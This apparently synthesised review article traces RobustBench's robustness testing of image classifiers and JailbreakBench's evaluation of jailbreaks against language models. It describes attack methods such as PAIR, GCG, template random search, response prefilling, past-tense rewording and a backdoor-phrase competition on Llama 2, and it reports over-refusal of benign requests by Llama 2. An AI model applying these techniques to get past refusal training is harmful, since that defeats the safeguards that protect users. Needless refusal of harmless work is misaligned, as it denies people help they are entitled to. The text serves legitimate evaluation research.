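# From RobustBench to JailbreakBench: standardized robustness evaluation for language models

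## How RobustBench measured the robustness of image classifiers

RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "deer" or "truck". It ranks them by how often they still classify pictures correctly when someone has deliberately altered the pictures to fool them. Eight researchers, most of them at Tübingen, EPFL and Princeton, launched it in 2020. In 2024, five of them and other colleagues built JailbreakBench, which applies the same idea to prompts that get language models to produce content their developers trained them to refuse. Much of JailbreakBench's vocabulary, and several of the disputes around it, come from the work on images.

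### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. With images, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. For example, shifting the colour values in a photo of a deer by a few units each, in carefully chosen directions, can make a classifier that had labelled the photo correctly label it "horse" instead.

How hard this is depends on what the attacker may do, so any measurement needs a threat model: a statement of what an attacker may change, knows and can access. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, assume an attacker who knows the whole network, a setting called white-box. They describe the permitted changes as a set $\Delta$. A classifier $f$ takes an image $x$, gives each class $c$ a score $f(x)_c$, and answers with the class that scores highest. If $y$ is the correct class,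 an alteration $\delta$ succeeds when

$$\arg\max_{c} f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \delta \in \Delta .$$

The best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and sets $\Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255\}$. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number in the image. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so the attacker may change every value in the image by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. The bound is this tight so that the correct class should not change. Separate rankings cover other datasets and another way of measuring distance, and some cover "common corruptions" such as fog or noise, which involve no attacker.

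Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs a classifier still gets right under every change the threat model allows. Checking all permitted changes is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method does it in reasonable time as the networks grow. Researchers instead run an attack, which searches for one change that makes the classifier fail. If the attack succeeds on 40 images out of 100, robust accuracy is at most 60%, and the best possible attack would succeed on at least 40%. Robust accuracy may be much lower than 60%, because a better attack might fool the classifier on some of the remaining images.

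Certification methods give lower bounds on robust accuracy by proving that no permitted change can fool a network on a given image. One network in the CIFAR-10 ranking has a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two. But the same network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. For most networks, the provable bound is far below the true robust accuracy, so Croce and colleagues measure only upper bounds.

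### Why published defenses looked better than they were

If an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, a defense can score well either by making the classifier harder to fool or by making it harder to search for the changes that fool it. Readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

The usual search is projected gradient descent. It computes the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the image most increase the classifier's error, takes a step in that direction, moves the result back into the permitted set if necessary, and repeats. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many failures of this search to its fixed step size and to cross-entropy, the error measure it usually tries to increase. When a network is nearly certain of its answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy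 gets so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves the search without a direction to step in. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, even though it changes none of the network's decisions. One published classifier was right on 81.30% of unaltered images and 79.67% of images under an attack on the cross-entropy. The same kind of search reduced its accuracy to 41.16% when it used an error measure that ignores the scale of the scores.

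Such cases were common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) made adaptive attacks a required part of any defense proposal. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular model or defense under test, whereas a static attack is applied unchanged to everything. By 2020 nearly all new defenses came with some adaptive evaluation. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then selected thirteen of these defenses from leading conferences and circumvented them all in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The original evaluators had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without working out what the new defense required.

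Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A ranking, however, needs a test that is the same for every entry and practical to run a hundred times. More than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples had already appeared, and without an independent test readers could not tell which of the proposed defenses worked. Croce and colleagues expected a fixed test to be accurate for most models, provided that the benchmark excluded the kinds of model on which fixed tests are known to fail.

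### AutoAttack and the rules around it

The fixed test is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that Croce and Hein had assembled so that nobody has to tune it for each model. RobustBench runs them in order:

1. A gradient search on the cross-entropy, which adjusts its own step size according to the progress it is making.
2. The same search on a margin between the classifier's top scores, which rescaling cannot hide.
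3. An attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
4. The Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes, looks at the scores that come back, and keeps what helps.

Each attack runs only on the images for which all earlier attacks failed, so a classifier gets credit for an image only if all four fail. The variety of attacks matters more than the strength of any one. Croce and Hein found classifiers on which one of the four failed almost completely, but at least one other always worked well. For 48 of 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper, by more than ten points in 13 cases. For the remaining model, it came within 0.03 points. Even so, Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses.

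RobustBench also restricts which classifiers it admits. A classifier must have gradients that are generally non-zero, because a network that rounds its inputs to coarse steps, for example, leaves a gradient search with no gradient to follow. Its forward pass, the computation from image to answer, must be deterministic. A network with random components may answer the same image differently on two runs, which changes the definition of robust accuracy. The forward pass must also not contain an optimization loop, since computing gradients through one takes a great deal of computation or does not work.

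These rules exclude some good work, including certain randomized defenses with mathematical guarantees, and Croce and colleagues accept that they could discourage entire lines of research. They judged reliable results for fewer models to be more useful than unreliable results for all, and promised to relax the rules once standard tests exist for the excluded types. A recent defense illustrates the problem the rules address. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) added a component to existing robust classifiers that makes their behavior change abruptly as the input changes. Wang warned that ordinary gradient attacks would give a false sense of security about this defense, and had to devise a separate evaluation that combines AutoAttack with attacks on several stand-in models.

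RobustBench's maintainers run the evaluation themselves instead of copying numbers from papers. Submitters must supply the trained network and a public paper describing the method. An entry without the network can stay temporarily but is marked as unverified. The results are stable across random seeds. Over four runs, one network's robust accuracy averaged 62.82%, with a standard deviation of 0.016 points. An evaluation took about twelve hours on a single graphics processor.

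RobustBench lists each model's best known robust accuracy, the lowest that any attack has reached, next to its AutoAttack result. Anyone may submit a stronger attack to lower this figure. These submissions bring adaptive attacks into a benchmark built on a static one, and they guard against defenses that their designers fit, knowingly or not, to AutoAttack's four attacks.

The last part is the model zoo, a library from which anyone can load most of the ranked networks with two lines of code. By 2021 it held more than 80 networks. Until then, researchers had tended to test new attacks on the same two well-known defenses, which risks producing attacks that work on little else.

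### The Xiao model and the warning flag

A network published by Xiao and colleagues in 2020 shows both what the fixed test catches and what it misses. Each layer keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, making the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues explain that the gradient at any point therefore describes only a tiny region around it and is of little use in deciding where to search. The designers intended this as a defense against gradient attacks.

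| Test of the Xiao network | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| No attack | 79.28% |
| Designers' own evaluation | 52.4% |
| Gradient search, cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| Gradient search, score margin | 32.34% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| AutoAttack (all four combined) | 18.50% |
| Square Attack, many restarts | 7.40% |

FAB did not fool the network on any image, while the Square Attack, which uses the least information about the network, did best of the four. An attack with more information should do at least as well as one with less, so when the Square Attack does best, something is probably wrong with the gradients. On a standard adversarially trained network, which is trained on adversarial examples, the margin search lowers accuracy to 44.28% and the Square Attack only to 53.10%.

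Croce and colleagues then tried one of the simplest adaptive attacks, repeating the Square Attack from many random starting points, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack had exposed about 34 points of the overestimate, which was most of it, but its accuracy figure was still more than twice as high as 7.40%. Even 7.40% is only an upper bound on the network's robustness. On another network with the same defense, Tramèr and colleagues used an attack that averaged gradients over many nearby points and reduced accuracy to 0.16%, compared with the 50.0% the designers had reported.

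Because of this case, AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever the Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks had reached, and RobustBench flags the entry in its ranking as potentially unreliable. In 2021 the Xiao network was the only entry flagged. The flag is useful, but a defense can mislead AutoAttack without triggering it.

### The ranking in 2026

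AutoAttack has overestimated the robustness of networks near the top of RobustBench's table. In April 2026, RobustBench ranked a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues first for CIFAR-10, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. MeanSparse, the same network with an extra component added after training, ranked second. It reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but 73.10% under a stronger attack that replaces the added component with a smooth substitute when computing gradients. The entry carries no warning flag. A second MeanSparse entry, built on a different network, also scores higher than its base network under AutoAttack and lower under the stronger attack. The same reversal appears in RobustBench's ranking for CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes.

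Readers sometimes use the wrong column. In *VanillaBench*, for example, Bunzel (2026) calls MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model and cites the 75.28% figure.

It is doubtful that anyone still maintains the RobustBench leaderboard. Its newest entries date from 2024. The project's description calls it "actively maintained", but that remark is undated, and the latest news item there is from May 2022. Researchers still used the leaderboard in 2026, but it is safer to read it as showing the state of the field in 2024.

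### What the number means

Within its threat model, the ranking has shown which defenses work. Adversarial training held up, and the most robust networks in 2021 were all variants of it, improved by extra data and refinements to the training procedure. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.04%, for the 2018 network that established the method, to 73.71% six years later. Many ideas that sounded cleverer rank at the bottom of the table, several of them at or near zero.

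The ranking is less informative about how much accuracy networks lose on unaltered images in exchange for robustness. It gives each network's accuracy on these images but includes only one ordinarily trained network for comparison. Bunzel compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones and found that the robust models were on average 12 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

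It also cannot certify that a system is safe to deploy, as Croce and colleagues state. The 8/255 bound is realistic where an attacker can feed a digital image straight into the classifier, but attacks in the physical world look quite different. Robustness to one kind of change also need not carry over to another. In an example from the project's documentation, an ordinary network classified 74.4% of heavily fogged images correctly, while three adversarially trained networks got between 22.0% and 38.8% right. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption. For the multimodal systems now in use, which take in both images and text, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds no defense that is at once scalable, provable and robust in practice.

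In the 2021 version of the RobustBench paper, Croce and colleagues wrote that the benchmark's "structure and principles should apply" to other tasks and domains, including natural language processing, and they asked for help from people who knew those fields.

Robustness evaluation uses different terms for language models. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to produce harmful content anyway. Because the model answers in free text rather than with one of ten labels, a judge has to decide whether the attack worked. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. The attack success rate is the share of behaviors, the specific harmful requests in a test set, for which the judge marks the attack as successful.

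## What JailbreakBench took from RobustBench and what it changed

Five RobustBench authors also worked on JailbreakBench: Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce, Edoardo Debenedetti, Nicolas Flammarion and Vikash Sehwag. Six researchers at the University of Pennsylvania joined them, as did Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, first author of the 2020 study of adaptive attacks. Several of these researchers would be ranking their own work. The benchmark's first entries included two methods from the Pennsylvania group: PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another, and SmoothLLM, a defense. They also included a random-search attack designed by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion.

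*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) describes a field with much the same problems that image robustness research had in 2020. Researchers calculated success rates and costs differently, so their results could not be compared. Many withheld their prompts or code, or tested on commercial models that kept changing.

### An open attack inside a fixed test

RobustBench's attacker looks for an alteration $\delta$ within a small permitted set $\Delta$. Chao and colleagues define the attacker's task for language models as follows:

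$$\text{find } P \in \mathcal{T}^{\star} \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P),\, G) = \text{True}.$$

Here $G$ is the harmful request, $P$ is the attacker's prompt, and $\mathcal{T}^{\star}$ is the set of texts of any length. A jailbreak needs no limit like $\Delta$, because the judge compares the response with $G$ regardless of $P$.

AutoAttack can run unchanged on every classifier in RobustBench because all of them are tested against the same permitted input changes and have usable gradients. Defenses for language models vary more. SmoothLLM queries the model with several randomly altered copies of a prompt, while a perplexity filter blocks prompts that look statistically unlike ordinary text. A prompt that gets past one may fail against the other. Chao and colleagues expected attacks to differ from defense to defense, so they standardized the rest of the evaluation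 and let submitters design the attacks.

The framework comes with four models: Vicuna-13B, Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, in versions from 2023 and January 2024. Each gets a standard system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. By default, each writes 150 tokens, or about a hundred words. The models always choose the most probable next token, which removes most of the randomness but not all of it. Running Vicuna through a cloud provider instead of locally changed success rates by up to three points. Chao and colleagues did not measure how much a score varies when someone repeats the attack from scratch.

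| | RobustBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked | Image classifiers | Attacks on language models, and defenses |
| Fixed | The attack (AutoAttack), the test images, the size of the permitted change | The behaviors, the judge, the system prompts, the decoding settings |
| Left open | How the classifier works, within the restrictions | The attack, the prompt length, the defense |
| Restricted | No zero gradients, randomness or optimization loops in the classifier | No changes to the system prompt, no writing the start of the model's response, no use of the official judge |
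| Test of success | The predicted class differs from the correct one | A language model reads the request and the response and gives a verdict |
| Archived | Trained networks | Prompts, responses, verdicts and metadata |

RobustBench runs the same test on every classifier it ranks, whereas a JailbreakBench score describes one attack on one model. A low success rate may therefore mean that the model is robust or that the attack was a poor choice for it. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that testing a defended model with prompts that worked on an undefended one gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Their documentation lists relying on stored prompts without an adaptive attack as an unsuitable use of the benchmark. But their first table of defenses used this method, which they call possibly the simplest type of evaluation.

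JailbreakBench accepts any kind of model or defense, on the view that the field is too young to have settled rules. It bans attacks from altering the system prompt or the start of the response, which the paper names as a limitation because real attackers can sometimes do both. The benchmark also covers only text, although many models accept images and sound.

### The harmful requests and their harmless counterparts

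The dataset, JBB-Behaviors, contains ten behaviors in each of ten categories, which Chao and colleagues chose with reference to OpenAI's usage policies. The categories are harassment and discrimination, malware and hacking, physical harm, economic harm, fraud and deception, disinformation, sexual content, privacy, expert advice, and government decision-making. A request for tailored medical advice therefore counts as much toward the score as a request for malware.

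Chao and colleagues wrote 55 of the behaviors themselves. They took 27 from HarmBench (another 2024 jailbreak benchmark) and the competition that preceded it, and 18 from AdvBench, an older collection. Many existing collections contained duplicates or requests that no model could fulfil, so they checked that each behavior was unique and that a written response could satisfy it. They kept the number at 100 to make evaluation fast, but a small set makes the results less precise. If the behaviors were a random sample of possible harmful requests, an attack success rate of 34% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

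JailbreakBench pairs each harmful behavior with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request for a business model for a fake charity with a request for a description of businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. RobustBench did not need such pairs because a classifier must always name a class and loses accuracy if it names the wrong one. A language model, however, can block every jailbreak by refusing all requests, including harmless ones.

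The maintainers flag any model or defense that refuses more than 90% of the benign requests. This threshold is lenient enough that Llama 2 passes, although it refused more than 60% of them without any added defense, compared with 9% for Vicuna. Chao and colleagues describe the check as a quick way to spot overly cautious systems and recommend standard tests of usefulness alongside it. They also note that some of the benign requests are borderline and that developers might disagree about whether a model should answer them.

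### Artifacts and submissions

RobustBench's model zoo gave attack designers a range of networks to test their attacks on, while JailbreakBench's repository gives defense designers a range of attacks to test against. Each jailbreak artifact in the repository contains the prompt, the model's response, the judge's verdict, and metadata such as the attack's settings and the number of queries it needed. The first artifacts came from four attacks: PAIR, the random-search attack, the gradient-based attack GCG, and a handwritten template from Jailbreak Chat, a public collection of jailbreaks that has since gone offline.

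Stored responses matter most for commercial models. Nobody outside OpenAI can archive GPT-4 the way RobustBench archives a network, and OpenAI can change the model at any time. Chao and colleagues report that GCG's success rate on OpenAI's models fell to about 5% after they released the artifacts, probably because of safety patches.

To enter an attack, a researcher submits a prompt for each of the 100 behaviors on both Vicuna and Llama 2, according to the project's instructions on the *jailbreakbench* page of Ecosyste.ms, an open-source software index. Researchers may leave out behaviors for which they found no prompt, and prompts for OpenAI's two models are optional. They also label the attack as white-box, black-box or transfer. Researchers submit defenses as code, which the maintainers review, and new models must be publicly available.

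Neither attacks nor defenses may use the official judge as a component, because a method that uses the judge could end up exploiting its mistakes. It is unclear how strictly the maintainers apply this ban, since the sample entry for PAIR in their instructions lists "jailbreakbench" as its judge model. They also reserve the right to read submissions and flag those with many false positives. The results appear on a website built from RobustBench's code, where visitors can filter entries by threat model and follow links to the artifacts.

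Earlier researchers had often kept successful jailbreaks private for fear of misuse. Chao and colleagues sent theirs to leading AI companies before publishing them. They argue that attackers gain little from the release because the code for most of the attacks was already public and search engines could find most of the information requested in the benchmark's 100 behaviors. Developers can train models on the stored prompts to make the models more resistant. The argument about search engines is reasonable for these behaviors and the models of 2024, but it would not apply to a model that can supply dangerous information a search engine cannot.

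### How often the judge agrees with people

To choose a judge for JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues tested how well six available judges matched human opinion. They collected 200 prompt-response pairs from jailbreak attempts, and three experts labelled each pair. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time, and Chao and colleagues used the majority vote as the correct label. They then added 100 benign examples from XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and ran the judges on all 300 examples.

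| Judge | Agreement with the labels | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

A false positive is a response that the judge wrongly counts as a jailbreak, and a false negative is a jailbreak that it misses. The percentages imply that 110 of the 300 responses were jailbreaks and 190 were not. The string-matching rule, which looks for set phrases in the response, wrongly counted 122 of those 190 as jailbreaks. Earlier work that relied on this rule could have considerably overstated how often attacks succeeded.

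Llama-3-70B and GPT-4 were almost equally accurate as judges, with 28 and 29 mistakes. Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B because its weights are public, so anyone can run the same judge in the future, whereas OpenAI could change or withdraw GPT-4. They instruct the judge to count a response as a jailbreak only if it contains harmful content that addresses the request in specific detail, so a response that agrees to help but never does so doesn't count.

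It is tempting to use these error rates to correct the published scores. Suppose that an attack's true success rate is $t$. The judge accepts 94.5% of the successful responses and 11.6% of the unsuccessful ones, so

$$\text{observed rate} = 0.945\,t + 0.116\,(1-t) = 0.116 + 0.829\,t .$$

PAIR's observed rate against GPT-4 was 34%. Subtracting 0.116 and dividing by 0.829 gives a true rate of about 27%. Against Llama 2, the observed rate was 0%, and the same calculation gives an impossible −14%. If the error rates applied to Llama 2's responses, the judge would have reported about 11.6% even for an attack that never worked.

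The judge's error rates depend on the kind of response. Llama 2 probably plainly refused most of PAIR's prompts, and such refusals are easy to recognize. The 190 unsuccessful responses in the study were a different mixture, with 100 from XSTest and 90 from failed attacks. The judge made 22 false positives, so its false positive rate on the failed attacks could be anywhere from zero, if all 22 were on XSTest, to 24%, if none were. The attack prompts also came from AdvBench, the source of only 18 of the benchmark's behaviors, and 160 of the 200 attempts targeted Vicuna. Correcting a particular score would require labeling a sample of responses from that attack on that model.

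The judge's errors can also change rankings if its error rates vary from one attack or model to the next. If the rates were the same everywhere, they would shrink the differences between attacks but leave the order intact.

### Whether a convincing response is a correct one

The official judge checks whether a response is specific but not whether it is true. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge that checks accuracy. It splits a response into steps, looks up each step on the web, tests whether the steps come in a workable order, and scores how far someone could get by following them. It rejected 26 of 51 multi-step responses (51.0%) that JailbreakBench had counted as successes. On three other datasets it rejected between 0% and 34.7%.

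Wu and colleagues treat these figures as disagreements between judges, since nobody established independently which verdicts were right. Their own judge also makes mistakes. In another test, it accepted as jailbreaks 42% of 154 responses in which models gave deliberately false answers instead of refusing, while five other judging methods accepted between 57% and 96%. On 262 responses with human labels, it agreed with the labels 91.6% of the time, about the same as StrongREJECT, an older and much simpler method, at 92.0%. The 51.0% is therefore good evidence that many of JailbreakBench's successes are doubtful, but a poor estimate of how many are wrong.

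The two judges also measure different things. If a model tries to give harmful instructions but gets them wrong, someone testing refusal training should count that as a failure, while someone estimating the harm an attacker could do would count it for less or not at all. Wu and colleagues offer their method as an addition to existing measures, and accept that for some requests, such as those about weapons of mass destruction, any response other than a refusal may be a failure. Their method is also expensive and slow for a public leaderboard. A thousand responses cost about $200 and take nine hours if judged one at a time, because each needs around eight model calls and five searches, while a simple judge needs one call.

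Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues in which model judges relied on toxic-sounding language as a cue. They also cite a study from the same year in which Huang and colleagues reduced the variance between judges by at least 76% by writing separate criteria for each request. Chouldechova and colleagues argued in 2025 that comparisons of attack success rates across different set-ups are often invalid.

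*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) gives an example of such a comparison. Two attacks, QueryAttack and Past-Tense, have published success rates of 82.2% and 88.0%. The QueryAttack rate comes from AdvBench's requests with GPT-4 as the target, and the Past-Tense rate from JailbreakBench's requests with GPT-4o as the target, so the two rates can't be used to tell which attack is stronger.

### Who uses it, and its state in 2026

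GPT-4o is not one of JailbreakBench's four models, and the Past-Tense result reflects how researchers have typically used the benchmark. They take one part and supply the rest themselves. Within two months of the first version, different groups had used the artifacts, the judge's instructions and the behaviors, including Google's Gemini 1.5 team, according to Chao and colleagues. JailbreakBench's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, shows 30,200 downloads of the behaviors. The software that runs the standard evaluation had 323 downloads a month, according to an Ecosyste.ms record last updated around August 2025. The two counts are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the behaviors have spread much further than the standardized test.

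The maintainers last updated the dataset on 26 September 2024. Ecosyste.ms recorded a change to the artifact repository on 6 November 2024, but its record was made that same day and would not show later additions. Work on the evaluation code continued until about mid-2025. In 2024, Chao and colleagues planned to update the benchmark periodically and retest the commercial models, though their dataset documentation ruled out major updates. The four standard models are now far behind current ones.

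Stanford AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank*, a catalogue of individual AI test results from 270 benchmarks, marks JailbreakBench as saturated, but its entry, *JailbreakBench*, does not define the term. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are no longer statistically distinguishable, though they and their colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition. Scores on a jailbreak benchmark could become indistinguishable because attacks succeed on every model or because they fail on every model, which are opposite results for safety.

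The Stanford entry covers stored outputs from five jailbreak methods on ten systems. Under Akhtar and Reuel's definition, the "saturated" label would mean only that these methods no longer distinguish the best of those ten systems, and a stronger attack might distinguish them again. The catalogue also marks HarmBench as saturated, but the responses in Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* entry come from direct requests for each behavior, without any of HarmBench's sixteen attack methods, so neither label is evidence that current models resist jailbreaks.

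## What attack experiments on language models showed about fixed tests

JailbreakBench's first results, from 2024, show how much a score depends on whether the attack suits the model. Chao and colleagues ran four attacks on each of the four standard models:

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| Jailbreak Chat template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
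| Random search with a template | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

The random-search attack succeeded on 90% of the behaviors on Llama 2, but someone who had only the first three attacks would have concluded that the model was nearly immune. The Jailbreak Chat template probably failed on OpenAI's models because it was popular enough for OpenAI to patch. GCG needs a model's gradients, which OpenAI does not provide, so its scores on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from prompts found on Vicuna and transferred to those models.

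The random-search attack also averaged only 25 queries per behavior on Llama 2, compared with 256,000 for GCG, but the figure of 25 excludes the queries used to prepare the attack's template and starting text.

### Why reused prompts flatter a defense

Chao and colleagues tested defenses by replaying these prompts. For each behavior $G_i$, an attack had produced a prompt $P_i$ on the undefended model. They sent $P_i$ to the same model with a defense added, written here as $\mathrm{LLM}_D$. If a verdict of True counts as 1 and False as 0, their score is the left side of

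$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}_D(P_i),G_i)\;\le\;\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\max_{P}\,\mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}_D(P),G_i).$$

The right side is the worst-case attack success rate, the share of behaviors for which at least one prompt would work. The stored prompt is one of the prompts considered on the right, so the left side can never be larger, but it can be far smaller. As with RobustBench's upper bounds, the error makes the system look more robust than it is. Both sides count what the judge accepts as a success, so false positives can still push a score above the true rate.

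The results for Vicuna show how much depends on the stored prompts:

| Defense on Vicuna | PAIR | GCG | Jailbreak Chat | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 80% | 90% | 89% |
| SmoothLLM | 55% | 4% | 73% | 68% |
| Perplexity filter | 69% | 3% | 90% | 88% |
| Erase-and-Check | 0% | 17% | 1% | 24% |
| Synonym substitution | 22% | 11% | 17% | 2% |

The perplexity filter stops GCG because GCG's prompts look unlike ordinary text. By 2023 other researchers had published attacks that search for ordinary-looking text, so GCG's 3% success rate against the filter is little evidence of how well an attacker who knows about the filter would do. Synonym substitution, which swaps about one word in twenty, cut the random-search attack's success rate from 89% to 2%. Chao and colleagues found this surprisingly effective, but they did not rerun the search with the substitution in place.

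Some of the figures for OpenAI's models are hard to attribute to the defenses. PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 71% to 17% under the perplexity filter, although the same filter did not change PAIR's rate on Vicuna. GCG's success rate on GPT-4 rose from 4% to 15% under synonym substitution. OpenAI may have changed its models between the two runs.

### Attacks adapted to each model

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) tested how high success rates go when the attacker studies each model. They used 50 requests from AdvBench and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4, as judge, scored the response 10 out of 10. They adapted the attack to each model but not to each request.

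They started with a handwritten template that could be used with any request. When a model's next-word probabilities were available, they added a random search, which makes small changes to extra text in the prompt and keeps those that make a compliant answer more likely. The three had used the same idea in the Square Attack, which they developed with Matthias Hein and which is the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients. To save effort, they often started the search from text that had already worked on an easier request.

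| Model | Standard template alone | Best adapted attack | What they added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 100% | Nothing |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% | Random search |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 100% | Random search |
| R2D2 | 8% | 100% | A different kind of prompt, random search |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 100% | Random search |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 100% | A rewritten template, random search |

The second column shows the results a fixed test would have given. GPT-4o and Llama 2 would have appeared perfectly robust and GPT-3.5 defenseless, but an attacker who adapted could break all three on every request.

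Anthropic did not let users see its Claude models' output probabilities, so the three researchers tried attack text they had found using GPT-4. This worked on 96% to 100% of requests for four of the six Claude models and on none for Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. They then used a feature that lets users write the start of the model's response, and the attack worked on 100% of requests for all six. The 100% figure for Claude 2.1 is doubtful, because the attack took up to 100 attempts per request and the judge produced several false positives.

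JailbreakBench doesn't allow attackers to write the start of a model's response. Under that rule, the study's highest attack success rate on Claude 3 Opus would have been 0%. The adapted attack on GPT-4o would also break the benchmark's rules, because it put part of its text in the system prompt. An attack can also stop working because an interface changes, even if the model's refusal training doesn't. Two earlier attacks on OpenAI's models failed after the company changed a setting they relied on.

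The HarmBench developers trained R2D2 to resist one known attack, GCG, but it remained vulnerable to others. GCG succeeded on only 6% of requests, while the best attack before the work of Andriushchenko and colleagues reached 61%. They reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse prompts structured like GCG's, so they wrote one with a different structure. It succeeded on 90% of requests by itself and on 100% with random search.

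The 6% and 61% come from HarmBench, which used different requests and a different judge, so the exact gap to 100% is uncertain. The 2024 study also tested the standard template with random search on R2D2, using the same 50 requests and the same judge as the 100% result, and reached only 12%. The new prompt was less effective on models such as Llama 2.

Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that no single attack approach worked well enough on all the models. They also claimed that even a large suite of static attacks, such as HarmBench's, can significantly overestimate robustness. HarmBench's highest attack success rates were 38% on Llama 2 70B and 59% on GPT-4 Turbo, while the adapted attacks reached 100% and 96%. Differences in requests and judges account for an unknown part of those gaps, but the template results alone support the claim. They still recommend running static attacks alongside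 adaptive ones.

Even an adapted attack may fall short of the best possible one, and jailbreak experiments rarely show by how much. A 2024 competition allowed a rough estimate. The organizers had planted in each of five Llama 2 models a secret phrase that switched off refusals, and contestants had to find phrases with the same effect. A scoring model rated the responses, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The total score was 12.66 without any phrase, −30.22 with the phrases that won Andriushchenko and colleagues first place, and −37.48 with the organizers' own. The winning phrases thus achieved about 86% of the score reduction that the organizers' phrases did.

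### One attack with scores of 54% and 3%

Test conditions can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. For GCG on Llama 2 7B, Andriushchenko and colleagues cite a rate of 54% from the 2023 paper that introduced PAIR, while JailbreakBench reports 3%.

Chao and colleagues suggest that GCG scored lower in their benchmark than in earlier work mainly because the behaviors were harder and the judge was stricter. However, harder behaviors explain little of the gap on Llama 2. The earlier test used AdvBench requests, and GCG succeeded on only one (6%) of the 18 JailbreakBench behaviors taken from AdvBench. If its true success rate on such requests were 54%, the chance of one success or fewer would be about 2 in 100,000. Harder behaviors are a good explanation for the random-search attack's drop from 100% in the adaptive study to 90% in the benchmark, where it succeeded on 100% of the AdvBench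 behaviors and 85% of those written for JailbreakBench.

The difference in judges could explain more of GCG's gap. The earlier figure of 54% used GPT-4 as the judge, and JailbreakBench's 6% used Llama-3-70B. The two judges were about equally accurate in JailbreakBench's judge study, but in a later experiment on eight models, described below, success rates were 17 to 42 points higher with GPT-4 as the judge. Even a 42-point difference would not explain the whole 48-point gap.

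JailbreakBench also gives Llama 2 a system prompt with safety instructions, which makes the model more resistant, so attacks succeed more easily in tests without it. Chao and colleagues ran GCG with its default settings, but a longer search or repeated attempts might have succeeded more often. The two scores alone cannot show how much each choice contributed.

### A simple rewording that refusal training missed

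In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used JailbreakBench's 100 behaviors to test a much simpler attack that requires only ordinary access to the model. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each request as a question about the past, in up to 20 versions, and counted a success if any version worked.

| Model | Direct request, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama-3-70B judge |
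|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% |
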